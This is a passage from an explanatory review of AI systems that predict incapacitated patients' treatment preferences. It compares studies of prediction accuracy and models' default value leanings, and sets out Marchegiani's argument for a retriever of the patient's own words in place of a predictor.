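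Fine-tuning on a group's choices worked better than examples. Using the low-rank method and a small set of human decisions, Dickerson and colleagues brought the models' choices substantially closer to the population's. The models had seldom chosen a coin flip before, and fine-tuning made them do so more often, but it didn't fully reproduce how people's indecision varies. For example, people might flip a coin for half of the difficult pairs and a tenth of the easy ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a model that flips a coin for 30 percent of both matches the average, but it flips too often on easy pairs and too rarely on difficult ones.

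### Why the results differ

The scores in these studies range from 53 to 87 percent, partly because the tests had little in common.

| Study | Predictor | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiha and colleagues | A system trained on dilemmas | Patients' value ratings, scenario answers and free text | 81.7% |
| Sim and colleagues | An AI agent | Participants' values and goals, with corrections between scenarios | 86.7% |
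| *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* | GPT-4 | Synthetic patients' earlier choices | 53% with five examples, about 70% at best |
| Dickerson and colleagues | A small neural network | People's choices between kidney patients | 82% |

The most important difference may be the data each model can use. Someone who writes that she wouldn't want to be a burden to her children has given a reason that applies to many decisions, whereas a choice of treatment A over treatment B is a single answer with several possible explanations. A language model can use the written reason, but a logit model can't take it as input. The 15-point gain in Thiha and colleagues' study fits this explanation, although it combines the effect of free text with that of more scenario answers, which a logit model could also have used.

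The tasks also differ in difficulty. Designers of choice experiments often make the options close on purpose, and even a perfect model will often be wrong about close choices. A scenario written for a workshop may have an answer that most people find obvious.

The age of the models also limits the conclusions. GPT-4 and several models in the kidney study are generations older than those researchers tested on clinical decisions in 2026, such as GPT-5.2. A newer model might use ten examples much better. A fair test would give the same patients' answers to a current language model, a logit model and a relative, and have all three predict the same held-out choices.

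### Whose values fill the gaps?

When a patient's words don't settle a question, a language model will still produce an answer. Starke and Jox warned that this answer could reflect the view most common in the model's training data while sounding like the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that researchers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning outweighs the original training, and that only experiments can show how well this works. Recent studies of medical advice show what models advise by default.

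In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Mistral Large and Ernie 4.5 VL. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against her will. The researchers asked each model to answer each case ten times as an experienced physician.

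They then inferred the models' values much as one would infer a respondent's. Each recommendation was scored +1, 0 or −1 on four values, according to whether it promoted the value, left it alone or violated it. The values were autonomy, the patient's best interest, avoiding harm, and justice. If Δ is the difference between the two recommendations' scores on a value, the model of the choice is

log-odds of choosing the first = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄.

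This is a logit model with values in place of attributes. Most of the language models had priorities within the range found among the physicians, so their advice wouldn't seem strange coming from a doctor. But physicians disagree with one another much more than a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same recommendation. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. Patients who ask the same model will therefore usually get the same advice, even when different doctors might have advised them differently.

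The inferred priorities depend on how people score the recommendations. When other physicians rescored the recommendations, pairs of physicians gave the same score only 59 percent of the time on average. Most disagreements were about whether a recommendation affected a value at all, and few were about the direction of the effect.

A model with leanings could still follow a patient's stated preferences. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this by adding a statement from the patient to a case description, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. The study used 12 such statements and, for comparison, a version with no stated preference. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

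| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement, as a share of the largest possible | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 62.5% |

Every reply acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The paper reports this in one passage as 3 to 7 percent of the largest possible shift, but its index gives 13 to 27 percent. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it answered didn't make it more responsive to them. A family that reads "given her wish to avoid burdensome treatment" at the top of a recommendation therefore can't assume that the wish changed the recommendation.

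A small shift isn't always a fault, though. A patient with chest pain may need the same tests whatever she thinks about risk, and a rating that starts at 2 can fall by only one point. Basu used two cases, ran each version once and relied on the models' ratings of their own recommendations, so the differences between models could easily change in a larger study.

A model's initial leaning could affect its prediction of what a person wants. Suppose one model starts with a utility of +1 for aggressive treatment and another starts with −1. Both read that a patient dislikes burdensome treatment, and both lower the utility by 0.8. The first now gives a 55 percent chance that she would want the treatment, and the second gives 14 percent. Although both models adjusted by the same amount, their predictions lead to opposite decisions because their starting utilities differed.

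Other studies suggest that such leanings are common. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models put equal distribution of resources above benefit to the patient. However, GPT-4.1 wrote all the dilemmas, and no patients, families or clinicians answered them for comparison. Outside medicine, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that models tended to overestimate what people would pay. Their estimates came closer to human ones when the prompt showed that the person had preferred cheaper options before. This may mean examples can correct a leaning, but evidence of thrift would lower almost any estimate, so the improvement could also come from two errors cancelling out.

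None of these studies had a model predict what a particular patient would choose. A model that leans towards aggressive treatment when giving advice might not do so when predicting a patient's choice. Researchers could check by reporting a predictor's accuracy separately for patients whose choices match the model's default and those whose choices don't. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time for the first group and 50 percent for the second has learned little about the patients who most need accurate predictions.

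### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

A more basic objection is that a personalized predictor adds nothing useful. Beatrice Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's emails and messages contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should read it themselves. Without such evidence, the predictor's output can only come from patterns in other people's writing, which the personalized version was supposed to avoid.

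In Marchegiani's example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, during a long conversation about a court case, she had messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her message is better evidence than the prediction, because it shows when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious. Fine-tuning discards most of that context, and no method can currently trace the model's prediction back to the message reliably.

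If Alice never wrote about anything similar, the model will still answer, perhaps in her style. Her family couldn't tell this guess from a prediction based on evidence, and might find it hard to ignore if it sounds like her.

In practice, the evidence is more likely to be mixed. Alice might have spent most of her life in a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and often told her family that she agreed. Recently she confided to a friend that she had begun to doubt this view, but she kept repeating it at home because she feared her family's judgment. A model fine-tuned on all these statements would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Giving recent or private statements more weight wouldn't solve the problem, since she expressed both views recently and in private.

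Marchegiani would use AI to find evidence instead. Her *patient preference retriever* splits the patient's messages into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Suppose a doctor asks whether Alice would want life support. The system turns the question into two statements, one for and one against, and finds the passages closest in meaning to each. The family then reads her exact words, with dates and sources, and decides what they mean.

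The retriever exposes more of the patient's private life than a prediction would. A search for her views on life support could reveal an affair, or something a friend told her in confidence. Using the retriever also involves some interpretation. In Marchegiani's illustration, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears among the signs that she might refuse life-sustaining treatment, but someone can want to donate her organs after death and still want every chance of surviving. A tired relative may accept such a classification as readily as a prediction.

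Earp and colleagues argue that their predictor needs to be compared only with relatives, who are often wrong, and that some patients have no relatives at all. They add that a language model can produce reasons for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient said she would never want to live as a friend's father did after his stroke, and that people can judge whether those reasons are good. This helps only if the email exists and the family can read it, and in that case the retriever would have helped them just as much.

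Their best reply is that the predictor would infer a person's underlying preferences and apply them to a situation she never discussed. Much of what people reveal about their values is useful evidence about a decision even though it isn't a statement about that decision, and the dilemma leaves this evidence out. Suppose a patient has answered 20 scenarios about life support, and her choices imply a weight of 0.05 for each percentage point of the chance that she will recover enough to go home, and −0.3 for each week on a ventilator. She now faces five weeks on a ventilator with a 50 percent chance of going home. The utility of treatment is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, which gives a 73 percent probability that she would accept. She didn't state this in any single answer, and a relative who read all 20 would have to work out the trade-off mentally.

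Marchegiani argues that instead of using a predictor based on questionnaires, people could read the patient's answers directly, or she could spend the time writing a directive. Reading her answers works when one of them closely matches the real case. When none does, someone has to infer what she would want. Directives often fail to cover the real case too.

This reply works much better for some versions of the predictor than for others. It supports asking people well-designed questions and fitting a model to their answers, and that can be a logit model, whose weights are visible. It gives little support to fine-tuning on emails and shopping histories, because nobody knows which trade-offs that material covers. Thiha and colleagues' result fits this division, since scenario answers and free text about medical decisions improved the predictions, but it doesn't cover old messages.

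Marchegiani accepts that a predictor could be more accurate than her argument suggests, and that only tests can show whether it is. She wants researchers to compare the predictor with the retriever as well as with surrogates, and thinks it would have to be much more accurate to make up for being harder to check. The comparison should measure the decisions that families reach with each kind of help, because the surrogates in the August 2026 study gained little from a system that far outperformed them.

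The two sides come closest to agreeing about patients who can still answer. Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that the predictor could draft a directive for a person to correct and approve while she has capacity, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. She could then catch wrong guesses, and by signing the directive she would make the decision herself. But people tend to approve whatever a form already says. If she answered each question before seeing the draft, as the workshop participants did, the comparison would show where the model's answers differ from hers, and she should discuss those questions with her doctor and family.
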